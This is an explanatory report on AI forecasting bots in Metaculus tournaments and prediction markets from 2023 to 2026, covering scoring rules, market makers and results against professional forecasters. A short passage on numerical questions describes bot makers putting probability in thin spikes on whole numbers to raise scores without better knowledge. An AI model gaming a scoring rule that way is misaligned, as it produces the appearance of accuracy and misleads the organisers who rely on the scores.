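# AI systems in prediction markets and forecasting competitions: what the results of 2023 to 2026 show

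## What is measured when an AI forecasts or trades?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events. For example, an election contract might pay out if a certain candidate wins and be worthless if she loses. In a forecasting tournament, entrants submit probabilities instead of trading, and the organisers score them once they know what happened. Since 2023, programs built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have taken part in both. The forecasting site Metaculus counted 173 of them in a single tournament in early 2026 (*FutureEval Spring Results*).

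One question about AI systems that forecast or trade is whether they are accurate, meaning that events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time and that their forecasts are at least as well informed as those of good human forecasters. A second question is whether people can rely on the price in a market where most or all of the traders are AI systems.

An AI that forecasts accurately on its own doesn't necessarily make market prices more accurate. A market price pools the opinions of many traders, and it improves on the typical trader only if their mistakes partly cancel. Traders that run the same model tend to be wrong on the same questions, so little cancels. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) set up a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded on questions with one right and one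 wrong answer. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and one copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. The margin of error on the market figure is about five points, so the experiment detected neither harm nor benefit from the nine extra traders. It also covered only one small model and one set of questions, which were designed around common misconceptions. Still, it is enough to show that testing forecasters one at a time doesn't establish how accurate prices will be when they trade together.

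### From question to probability

A forecasting bot is a program that uses one or more language models to research a question and submit a probability without human help. The simplest ones in serious use are probably Metaculus's own, which all use the same prompt so that the models can be compared.

Such a bot first downloads the question's title, background and exact criteria for deciding the answer. It then searches the internet, usually through a news service such as AskNews, and pastes a summary of the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with today's date. In the prompt, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview and asks it to write down, before answering, how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. Metaculus also reminds the model to lean towards the status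 quo, since the world mostly changes slowly. The model ends its answer with a probability. The program repeats the forecast five times, combines the numbers and submits the result.

The code around the model is called a scaffold, and competitors build much more elaborate ones. The documentation of *forecasting-tools*, a package for building Metaculus bots, includes an example with three separate rounds of research and five predictions from each. The winner of the spring 2026 tournament, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel and, according to its maker, takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide the question. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that prize winners in the autumn 2025 tournament used about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the rest. Many bot makers also adjust the final number, either with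 a statistical correction or by capping it so that it is never too close to 0% or 100%.

A forecasting tournament measures how well a language model and its scaffold perform together, including any bugs, rather than the model's forecasting ability alone. One of the best open-source bots lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units.

### Tournaments, play money and real money

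A forecasting tournament has no market price and nobody on the other side of a bet. In spring 2026, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half. Metaculus also pays Pro Forecasters, people with strong track records, to serve as a human benchmark. They had three days for each question they shared with the bots. Metaculus kept their forecasts hidden because, as it explained when it designed the series, a bot that copied the human consensus would do extremely well without being able to reason.

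Because people trade at the market price, every trader sees the current consensus before trading. A trader makes money only by knowing something that the price doesn't already reflect. Trading profit therefore measures something different from a tournament score, and a good forecaster can still lose money.

Manifold is the best-known play-money market. Its users bet a currency called mana, so an AI trader can be badly wrong there at almost no cost to its owner. Play money presumably also weakens other people's incentive to correct a bad price.

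Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) puts the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading real-money markets, at about 24 billion dollars in April 2026, up from less than 5 billion in September 2025. These figures count each contract at the full dollar it might pay, not at what the buyer spent. Since July 2024, sports have made up 80% of volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, while politics has made up 4% and 32%. A test that takes its questions from one of these platforms will have a similar mix of topics. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on 1,367 Kalshi events, 76% of which were sports events.

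### Scoring a probability

Counting correct guesses is not a good way to grade probability forecasts. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, for which Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both would pick Yes, so they are right equally often, even though Alice's forecast is exactly right and Bob's is much too confident.

The **Brier score** separates them. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

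Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who submits 50% every time scores 0.25. In the example, Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

The **logarithmic score** looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

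log score = ln(p of the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. In practice, it differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses a further 2.3 if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the same move adds only about 0.02 to the penalty for being wrong. This is probably why capping probabilities helps bots on Metaculus, where one very confident forecast based on a misread news story can cancel months of small gains.

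Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by submitting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The chance of rolling a six on a die is about 17%. Under this rule, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average and a dishonest forecast of 5% scores 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the 17% forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

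Raw scores have another weakness, which is that they depend on how hard the questions were. Metaculus therefore compares forecasters on the same question. Its **peer score** is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, times 100. For forecaster i among N:

peer score = 100 × (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ), summed over all the others j

Metaculus peer scores add up to zero across all forecasters on each question, and a score of 0 means average accuracy. On its main site, Metaculus averages the score over the time a question is open. For the bot tournaments it uses the "spot" version, which counts only the forecast standing at the close. Peer scores from different contests are hard to compare because the forecasters differ. The community prediction, Metaculus's combined forecast from all its users, has an average peer score of 14.8 on the main site,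 but Metaculus warns that the same score in a tournament full of bots would be a different achievement.

The **head-to-head score** is the peer score between just two parties. If the event happens, it is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p of the bot / p of the Pros)

and if it doesn't, the same formula applies to the probabilities of No. Suppose the bot submits 60% and the Pros submit 70%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. If it doesn't, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.4/0.3) = +28.8. The bot loses a little when the Pros' extra confidence turns out well and wins more when it turns out badly.

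Now suppose that the Pros were exactly right and the true chance was 70%. The bot's average result is then 0.7 × (−15.4) + 0.3 × 28.8, or about −2.2 points per question. This average is small compared with the 44-point difference between the two outcomes, so it would take around 350 independent questions like this one for the average to be two standard errors from zero. The spring 2026 comparison between bots and Pros had 99 questions. This is roughly why the Metaculus results have such wide margins of error, although on many real questions the two sides differ by more than ten percentage points.

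About a third of the tournament questions have a numerical answer instead of yes or no. For these, the forecaster submits a probability distribution, and the score is the logarithm of its density at the true value. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all their probability in thin spikes on the integers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the subject. People entering a curve by hand on a web page could hardly do this. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format with a fixed list of possible values when it finds them.

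**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, researchers sort forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and compare each group's average forecast with the share of its events that occurred. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (mₖ/m) × |fₖ − pₖ|

where m is the total number of forecasts, mₖ the number in group k, pₖ their average probability and fₖ the share that came true.

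Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A bot that submitted 33% for every one of them would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.22 without knowing anything about the individual questions. It would have lacked what Metaculus calls discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A low Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration error and Brier score can also rank the same forecasters differently. Among the five models that Yang and colleagues feature, Claude Sonnet 4 had the smallest calibration error but the third-best Brier score.

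### What a price means

The basic contract on a prediction market pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is p expects it to pay p dollars on average. At a price of 40 cents, anyone who puts the chance above 40% therefore expects to profit by buying, and anyone who puts it below 40% expects to profit by selling. If the price is still 40 cents when neither side wants to trade further, people read it as a probability of 40%.

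A market price only approximates the probability of an event, because traders pay fees and have to tie up money until the event is decided, and those with larger budgets move the price further. The prices of Yes and No often don't add up to 1 dollar, so Yang and colleagues rescale them before treating them as forecasts.

On Kalshi and Polymarket, prices come from an **order book**, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy Yes is at 58 cents and the best offer to sell is at 62, a trader who thinks Yes has a 70% chance buys at 62 cents until those contracts run out, then buys at the next offer, perhaps 65. Every trade needs someone on the other side, and one trader's gain is another's loss. If nobody posts an offer, there is no current price.

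Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised a way round the empty order book. In Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, he proposed market scoring rules, which act as a simple scoring rule when hardly anyone is trading and as an automated market maker when many people are. The logarithmic version, or **LMSR**, is a program that always quotes a price and is always willing to trade. It keeps count of the Yes shares (qY) and No shares (qN) it has sold, and works from a cost function:

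C = b × ln(e^(qY/b) + e^(qN/b))

price of Yes = e^(qY/b) / (e^(qY/b) + e^(qN/b))

A trader pays the value of the cost function C after the trade minus its value before. The operator chooses the liquidity parameter b, which determines how many shares it takes to move the price by a given amount.

In a new market with b = 100, the value that Begin and colleagues used, no shares have been sold and the price is 0.50. To raise it to 0.70, a trader has to buy Yes shares until e^(qY/100) equals 0.7/0.3, which takes qY = 100 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.7 shares. The cost function rises from 69.3 to 120.4, so she pays 51.1 dollars, or about 60 cents a share. If the event happens, her shares pay 84.7 dollars and she gains 33.6; otherwise she loses the 51.1.

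These amounts are differences in logarithmic score. The old price gave Yes a probability of 0.5 and hers gives it 0.7, and 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.5) = 33.6. For No, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, and 100 × (ln 0.3 − ln 0.5) = −51.1. A tournament that scored her forecast relative to the previous price would award her the same amounts.

Let a second trader now arrive who believes in 60%. He buys No shares until the price of Yes falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

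| Trade | Shares bought | Cost | Result if Yes | Result if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 84.7 Yes | 51.1 | +33.6 | −51.1 |
| 0.70 to 0.60 | 44.2 No | 15.4 | −15.4 | +28.8 |

His −15.4 and +28.8 are the bot's head-to-head scores against the Pros from the example above, now in dollars.

The money comes from the operator. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market-maker design, states that the operator's loss is b times the logarithm of the closing price divided by the opening price, for the outcome that occurred, regardless of the trades in between. In the table, the operator loses 18.2 dollars if the outcome is Yes and gains 22.3 dollars if it is No. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss as b × ln(n) for n possible outcomes, or 69.3 dollars here. An LMSR operator is in effect paying for information, up to a known maximum. *A New Understanding of Prediction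 Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) proves that any strictly proper and reasonably smooth scoring rule, not only the logarithmic one, corresponds to a market maker of this kind.

The equivalence rests on the assumption that traders push the price all the way to what they believe. That is the best policy for someone who is indifferent to risk, has enough money and thinks only about the trade at hand. But each AI trader in Begin and colleagues' market started with only 100 dollars and spent a share of its wealth equal to the gap between its confidence and the price. A trader with 90% confidence facing a price of 0.50 would therefore spend 40 dollars, which moves the price to about 0.66. Moving it to 0.90 would have cost 161 dollars, more than the trader had. The price in such a market depends on budgets and betting rules as well as beliefs, which is another reason why accurate forecasters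 don't guarantee an accurate price.

### Settlement

None of these numbers can be calculated until somebody decides how the question came out. That decision and the resulting payment or score are called the settlement. Good question writers fix the procedure in advance. For example, Metaculus used figures from the US Energy Information Administration to settle a question in its spring 2026 tournament on the average US petrol price in April, which was 4.103 dollars a gallon. Even so, Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327 questions.

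Tournament scores and contract payments both depend on an outcome, so they work only for questions that get an observable answer, preferably soon. The documentation of *forecasting-tools* includes a sample question on whether humans will go extinct before 2100, which the sample bot answers with 3%. If the answer is No, nobody can score the forecast before 2100, and if it is Yes, nobody will be left to score it or settle a contract. Other questions, such as whether a government's AI policy is wise, will never be decided by any date or data source. Question writers get around this with observable stand-ins, for example whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026 (it was). A bot's record on such stand-ins is evidence about its judgement on the larger matter only to the extent that the stand-ins are good ones.

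## How do the best bots compare with professional forecasters on Metaculus?

From July to October 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a forecasting tournament on Metaculus. They reported in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) that GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median forecast of the human participants. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of answering 50% every time.

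A year later, Metaculus began a regular series of bot tournaments, called AI Benchmarking at first and FutureEval since February 2026. In most seasons, ten Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. In spring and summer 2026 they still came out ahead, but by margins too small to distinguish from chance.

### How the comparison works

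Each season, Metaculus gives the bots a few hundred questions and gives the Pros about a hundred of them. It draws the Pros' questions at random from each week's list, with some constraints to spread them out. In Q4 2024, it instead chose questions for the Pros that looked a little harder and more uncertain than the rest.

Metaculus bars humans from taking part in a bot's forecasts and requires the bot to post its reasoning with each one. To prevent bots from copying, Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts and tries to avoid questions with close equivalents on other forecasting sites or in financial markets.

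The Pros and the bots work under different conditions. The Pros have two or three days for each question, during which they can see each other's forecasts and discuss the question in the comments. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period, which may give them slightly fresher news than a Pro who forecast on the first day and never updated.

To form the bot team, Metaculus takes the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros were not given. It then compares the team with the Pros on the questions they share. With 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, a few would do very well on any given 99 questions by luck, so choosing the team by its scores on the shared questions would count that luck as skill. The Pros also qualified on separate questions, through their record in earlier tournaments.

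Metaculus combines each team's forecasts into one. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. For a numerical question, it averages the members' probability distributions. The head-to-head score compares the two combined forecasts, and the season's result is the average score over the shared questions.

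In 2024, Metaculus used the bots' results on the other questions to decide how many bots to include in the team. In Q4 2024, the team had only one member, a bot named pgodzinai. Metaculus has used the top ten bots every time since.

### Six seasons of results

A negative score in this table means that the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bots entered | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
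|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Autumn 2025 | 134 | no published comparison | |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The bots competed in autumn 2025, but the history of Pro comparisons in Metaculus's spring report has no entry between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. For the latest season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, from which the approximate interval in the last row is derived. Wilson, who works at Metaculus, finds that the change from spring to summer is far too small to count as an improvement (p = 0.784).

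The first four seasons show no progress by the bots relative to the Pros. As Metaculus pointed out at the time, the intervals are so wide that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. There was still some evidence that the bots were improving. Metaculus kept entering a simple bot that ran GPT-4o, and its rank fell from 4th of 55 to 17th of 44, then to 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If that bot stayed about equally good, the others must have improved. However, Metaculus changed the bot's news source and made small changes to its prompt, so its own performance may have changed. The rank of a similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and fell more erratically.

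In the Metaculus report on Q1 2025, Wilson and Bash suggest two reasons why the gap didn't shrink. First, Metaculus introduced multiple-choice and numerical questions that quarter, and the bots were especially bad at multiple choice. Second, the Pros had been practising together for several months and had better AI tools for their own research. Some of the Pros told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped them more than the tools.

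The gap between the best bots and the professional forecasters shrank from 20 points in Q2 2025 to about one in spring 2026. That drop of 18.8 points is about four standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A change in the questions is harder to rule out. A head-to-head score is close to zero whenever the two teams agree, so a season of easy questions would shrink the gap even if the bots had not improved.

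The intervals show that the teams' scores moved closer together on individual questions, with the implied standard deviation falling from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. The more likely explanation is that good bots now arrive at roughly the same probabilities as the Pros, since there is no obvious sign that the questions got easier. Always leaning towards No would have worked fairly well in Q2 2025, when 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the bot tournament resolved No, but less well in spring 2026, when 67% did.

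### Why spring 2026 was neither a tie nor a clear win

The 95% interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37. It includes both zero and a Pro lead of four points, so the data do not establish that the Pros were better or that the two teams were equal.

To get a sense of these numbers, suppose every question has a true chance of 50% and the Pros always submit 50%. A bot team that submits either 42% or 58% at random will average about −1.3. One that submits 35% or 65% will average −4.7, close to the bottom of the spring interval. To reach the −20 of Q2 2025, the bots would have to submit about 21% or 79%. The spring results are therefore consistent with the bots being noticeably worse than the Pros or slightly better, but not with a gap as large as the one in Q2 2025.

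The Q4 2024 result is a good reason to be careful here. The bots' score of −8.9 that quarter was not statistically significant either (p = 0.079). Metaculus titled its report "Bots Are Closing The Gap", then titled the next quarter's "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". One reader of the Q4 report commented that he had first taken "not with statistical significance" to mean that the bots were almost as good as the Pros. But with only 96 questions, even a large difference can go undetected.

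The Spring 2026 results are much better evidence of near-parity than the Q4 2024 results, because their interval is less than half as wide, but they are still imprecise. If the scores stayed as spread out as they were in spring, Metaculus would need over 1,200 shared questions, or about thirteen seasons' worth, to measure the gap to within one point either way. Pooling the spring and summer results gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval of roughly −4.1 to 2.1.

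In the spring report, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if each side had an even chance of winning each question. But a forecaster can win most questions without being more accurate. In the earlier example, the Pros submit 70% and the bot submits 60%. If the true chance is 65%, halfway between them, the Pros win 65% of such questions by 15.4 points each and lose the other 35% by 28.8 points each, so their average lead is almost exactly zero.

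So a team that is merely more confident will win more often and lose by more when it loses. This matches Metaculus's finding that many of the bots' wins in spring 2026 were by larger margins than the Pros' wins. The Pros were more confident in Q4 2024, when the lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2% and the highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for pgodzinai. If they were also more confident in spring 2026, that would explain both the 64% and the average near zero.

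### Why most individual Pros still outranked every bot

Metaculus also ranks every Pro and bot individually on the shared questions. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, even though the two teams nearly drew.

Part of the explanation is that the ranking uses total scores, which penalises a bot for every question it doesn't answer. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.49 points over 94 questions, while the Pro ranked just above it averaged 20.57 over 98. GreeneiBot2 would have passed that Pro if it had answered all 99 questions with the same average. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, came 15th overall, although its average of 23.2 was higher than those of six of the ten Pros. It answered only 71 questions, which lowered its total and also makes its average very uncertain.

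The rest of the explanation is probably that the Pros were already working as a group. Each Pro could read the other nine forecasts before settling on their own, so an individual forecast already reflected some of the group's knowledge. Each bot worked alone, so taking the median of ten bots pools their separate research, while taking the median of ten Pros who have been talking for three days presumably adds less. The spring figures fit this account. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and the team of ten bots scored −1.25.

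The individual ranking is also quite uncertain. The Pros' average scores ranged from 18.6 to 25.3 points, each with a margin of error of six to eight points, and the best bot was well within that range. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because a ranking with more individuals is more likely to have one in the wrong place by chance.

The individual rankings show the same trend as the team scores. In Q4 2024, the Pro median beat all 32 bots that had answered enough questions, and 29 of those wins were statistically significant. The ten Pros took the first ten places in both Q1 and Q2 2025. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 they took six of the top ten places, including the first four. An AI also won that summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

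### What the Pros were better at

The Q4 2024 report has the most detail on where the Pros' lead came from. Both the Pros and pgodzinai were well calibrated that quarter, but the Pros had better discrimination. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on questions that resolved No, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai.

Metaculus thought that the Pros were generally better at finding information. One question was whether Nvidia would have the largest market value of any company at the end of 2024. The Pros knew that Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion and forecast 72%. The bot used an incorrect figure of $1.2 trillion and forecast 3%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points.

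The opposite happened on a question about whether the lowest temperature in Miami that December would stay at or above the highest in Anchorage. The Pros assigned this a probability of 86%, and the bot assigned it 12%. The answer was Yes, and the bot lost 197 points. This one question lowered the bot's average for the season by about two points, which is more than the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

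Metaculus added new question formats in 2025, so the results since then also show which kinds of question are hard for the bots. The table gives the bot team's head-to-head score, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Question type | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −9.8 (48) | −14.8 (55) | −2.5 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 (24) | −32.9 (17) | −5.0 (9) |
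| Numerical | −8.7 (20) | −23.2 (21) | +3.5 (21) |

The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions in all three seasons. This may be related to a problem in Q3 2024, when Metaculus split multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no questions and bots often gave the options probabilities that added up to more than 150%. The maker of pgodzinai suspects that his bot won in Q4 2024 largely because he had it group related questions and answer them together, which kept the answers consistent.

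The samples are too small to support much more than that. With only nine multiple-choice questions, one bad result of 45 points would account for the bots' whole deficit in spring. The positive score on numerical questions comes from 21 continuous-scale questions, whose scores were distributed too irregularly for Metaculus to calculate an interval. Bots may also have gained a little on these questions by concentrating probability on whole numbers.

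The change in question types explains very little of how the bots caught up with the Pros. Multiple-choice questions, which the bots were bad at, fell from 17 of the Pros' 93 questions in Q2 2025 to 9 of 99 in spring 2026. If the bots had repeated their Q2 2025 scores on each type with the spring 2026 mix of questions, they would have averaged about −19 instead of −20.

### Which models forecast best

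The Metaculus bots that share one prompt are a better guide to how well the models forecast than the competitors' bots, which all have different scaffolds. There were 4 of these shared-prompt bots in Q4 2024 and 65 in spring 2026. Here are the five that did best in spring 2026, with average peer scores calculated only among the Metaculus bots.

| Model | Average peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
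| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning effort | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, with reasoning | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.6 |

Metaculus doesn't call GPT-5.1 the best model, since the intervals overlap so much. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 ranked first, significantly ahead of the next-best model. In Q4 2024, newer models generally ranked higher, with OpenAI's o1-preview at 6.6 and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −9.9. By spring 2026, newer models didn't always do better, and the older o3 scored about the same as GPT-5.2.

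More reasoning did help in spring. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, and the version that spent more effort on reasoning before answering scored higher every time. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. If extra reasoning made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, it would win all eight about once in 256 tries. The actual chance is higher because all eight pairs answered the same questions. The evidence from Q2 2025 was mixed, with o3 doing worse at high effort than at its normal setting.

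The choice of search service hardly seems to matter. Eleven of the Metaculus bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched the web in different ways. The best of them averaged 3.5 points and the one using AskNews averaged 3.2, with wide margins of error on both.

The results on prompts are less clear. Metaculus used software to optimise a prompt for GPT-4.1 so that its forecasts would be close to the community prediction. In the autumn 2025 tournament, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.8 points per question with this prompt and 4.7 with the standard one, according to Metaculus's synthesis. Yet in spring 2026 a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh of the 65, ahead of several newer models.

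These single-prompt bots remain well behind the Pros. In May 2026, Metaculus put the best of them about 16 peer-score points below the Pros on its continuous leaderboard. It extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that such bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. The spring and summer results are compatible with this, because they come from teams of ten bots, most or all of which used much more elaborate scaffolds. But those results make the June 2027 estimate a poor guide to when the best available systems will catch up.

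### How much the scaffold adds

In the first four seasons, a simple Metaculus bot running a new model could compete with any other entry. Metaculus's o1 bot came first in Q1 2025, and its o3 bot came second in Q2 2025. Metaculus concluded that the model mattered most and that the scaffolding built around it added only a little. Many competitors had avoided o1 and o3 because of the cost, so they were using better scaffolding with weaker models.

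At least one bot was an exception. In Q1 2025, twsummerbot came 8th using GPT-4o, by then an outdated model. Wilson and Bash compared it with the Metaculus bot that ran GPT-4o with the standard prompt, which came 44th. The two bots' average scores were 5.5 and −5.5, and their intervals did not overlap. Twsummerbot let the model call tools repeatedly instead of giving it one batch of search results. Most of the other prize winners beat their equivalent Metaculus bots only slightly, or used several models at once and so had no equivalent.

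Scaffolds mattered more once nearly everyone had a good model. Of the 39 bot makers who described their methods in Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, covering autumn 2025, 34 used a frontier model. The five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves a bot's score as much as about nine months of model progress.

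The nine-month estimate is rough. At this rate, a lead of 5 points would equal less than six months, and a lead of 11 points about twelve. The estimate is probably also too high, because the five best bots were picked from a field of 134 by their results on the same questions used to measure their lead, so some of that lead must be luck. Later results still support the general direction. The best single-prompt bot came 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026, which was the first season with no Metaculus bot in the top ten.

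### What the bot makers' surveys can show

Metaculus surveys bot makers after each season and compares their answers with their bots' scores. In autumn 2025, bots that used more research sources tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.42. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, compared with one for the others. Bots in the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for prize winners in the bottom half.

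Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* repeats the exercise for spring 2026 with 48 bot makers. It tests 33 features of the bots against their average peer scores. The relationships from autumn mostly shrank or disappeared.

| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | r = 0.42 | r = 0.19 |
| Model calls per question | 28 for winners, 7 for others (p = 0.022) | r = 0.20 (p = 0.21) |
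| Capping extreme probabilities | r = 0.48, among winners only | r = −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | r = 0.38, among winners only | r = 0.02 |
| Hours of development | r = 0.08 | r = 0.32 |

The two surveys are not strictly comparable, since some of the autumn correlations cover only prize winners. Even so, the autumn results were a poor guide to what worked in spring.

The strongest correlation in the spring survey was with using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast (r = 0.42, p = 0.007). This would be statistically significant on its own, but it was one of 33 tests. If none of the features tested made a difference, one or two would still be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance, and four did. None remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Metaculus still expects the finding about model choice to hold up, because results from earlier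 seasons were in the same direction.

Even a significant correlation would not show that a feature makes a bot better. Somebody who pays for 28 model calls on every question probably also checks the logs and fixes bugs quickly, and any of these could explain a good score. Bugs matter a lot in these tournaments. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one competitor reports losing 90 points because nobody had told the bot to assume that the event in the question hadn't happened yet. The surveys also rely on what people say they did. A technique that helps when done well but is easy to get wrong can look useless.

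Prize winners are overrepresented in the survey because Metaculus requires them to answer it. In spring, 62% of the bot makers in the analysis had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participants. The survey therefore can't show whether losing bots whose makers didn't answer used the same methods as the winners.

Comparisons between bots that run the same model are better evidence that scaffolds help, because they rule out the model as the cause of any difference in performance. Finding out which part of a scaffold helps would require running bots that differ only in that part. Metaculus has done this for models and search services, but not for most of the features in the survey.

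In the spring survey, bots that looked up similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets tended to score higher (r = 0.34), although this too was not significant after the correction. ManticAI, a startup whose bot did better than any other competitor's in Q1 2025, also listed external forecasts among its data sources. Metaculus tries to choose questions that have no close equivalent elsewhere, which limits how much a bot can gain this way. But to the extent that the best bots do use market prices and other people's forecasts, their accuracy depends partly on human forecasters. They might do less well where no such forecasts exist, or where the prices they look up come from other bots.

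### Hobbyists and companies

Seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026 belonged to hobbyists, including two of the top three. In Q2 2025, students and hobbyists took the first three places, excluding the Metaculus bots, just ahead of several startups. The winner that quarter, known as Panshul42, published all his code. His bot writes one report on how often similar events have happened and another on the specifics of the case, then makes five forecasts with three models.

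Winning has not required much time either. Phil Godzin, a software engineer, spent between 15 and 40 hours on pgodzinai, the bot that won in Q4 2024. Four of the other prize winners that quarter spent less than 15 hours on theirs. Godzin used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both publicly available, and did not use o1-preview, the best of the models that Metaculus tested that season.

Hobbyists can compete mainly because the most expensive component, the language model, is available to everybody. Metaculus also provides free credits for models and searches, paid for by donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and a partnership with AskNews. Companies can add private data or train their own models, but so far this has not been enough to dominate the tournaments. In spring 2026, ManticAI came fourth and a startup called Preseen had two bots in the top five. But none of the ten best bots that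 season was clearly better than the others, so their exact order is weak evidence of who has the better method.

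## Do other contests and benchmarks agree?

The comparison between bots and Pros covers about a hundred questions a season, all from one organisation and nearly all about the next few months, but tests with other questions and other people give broadly similar results. In July 2026, the organisers of ForecastBench, a benchmark with far more questions, reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. Both results are less decisive than they sound. Some researchers claimed as early as 2024 that AI had caught up, but they tested it on questions whose answers were already public, and their claims have held up badly.

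### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs the Cup in three four-month seasons a year, with about four new questions each week. People and bots answer the same questions. In summer 2026, topics included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 season and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. It puts a season at about fifty questions. Partway through the summer season, Metaculus users gave bots a 15% chance of winning it. When it ended on September 5, AIs had come first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, beat four startups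 that had together raised more than $15 million.

The number of entrants makes these results sound more impressive than they are. Metaculus counted 1,130 entrants in spring, but only 54 forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Points add up over the season, so most of the others had little chance of finishing near the top.

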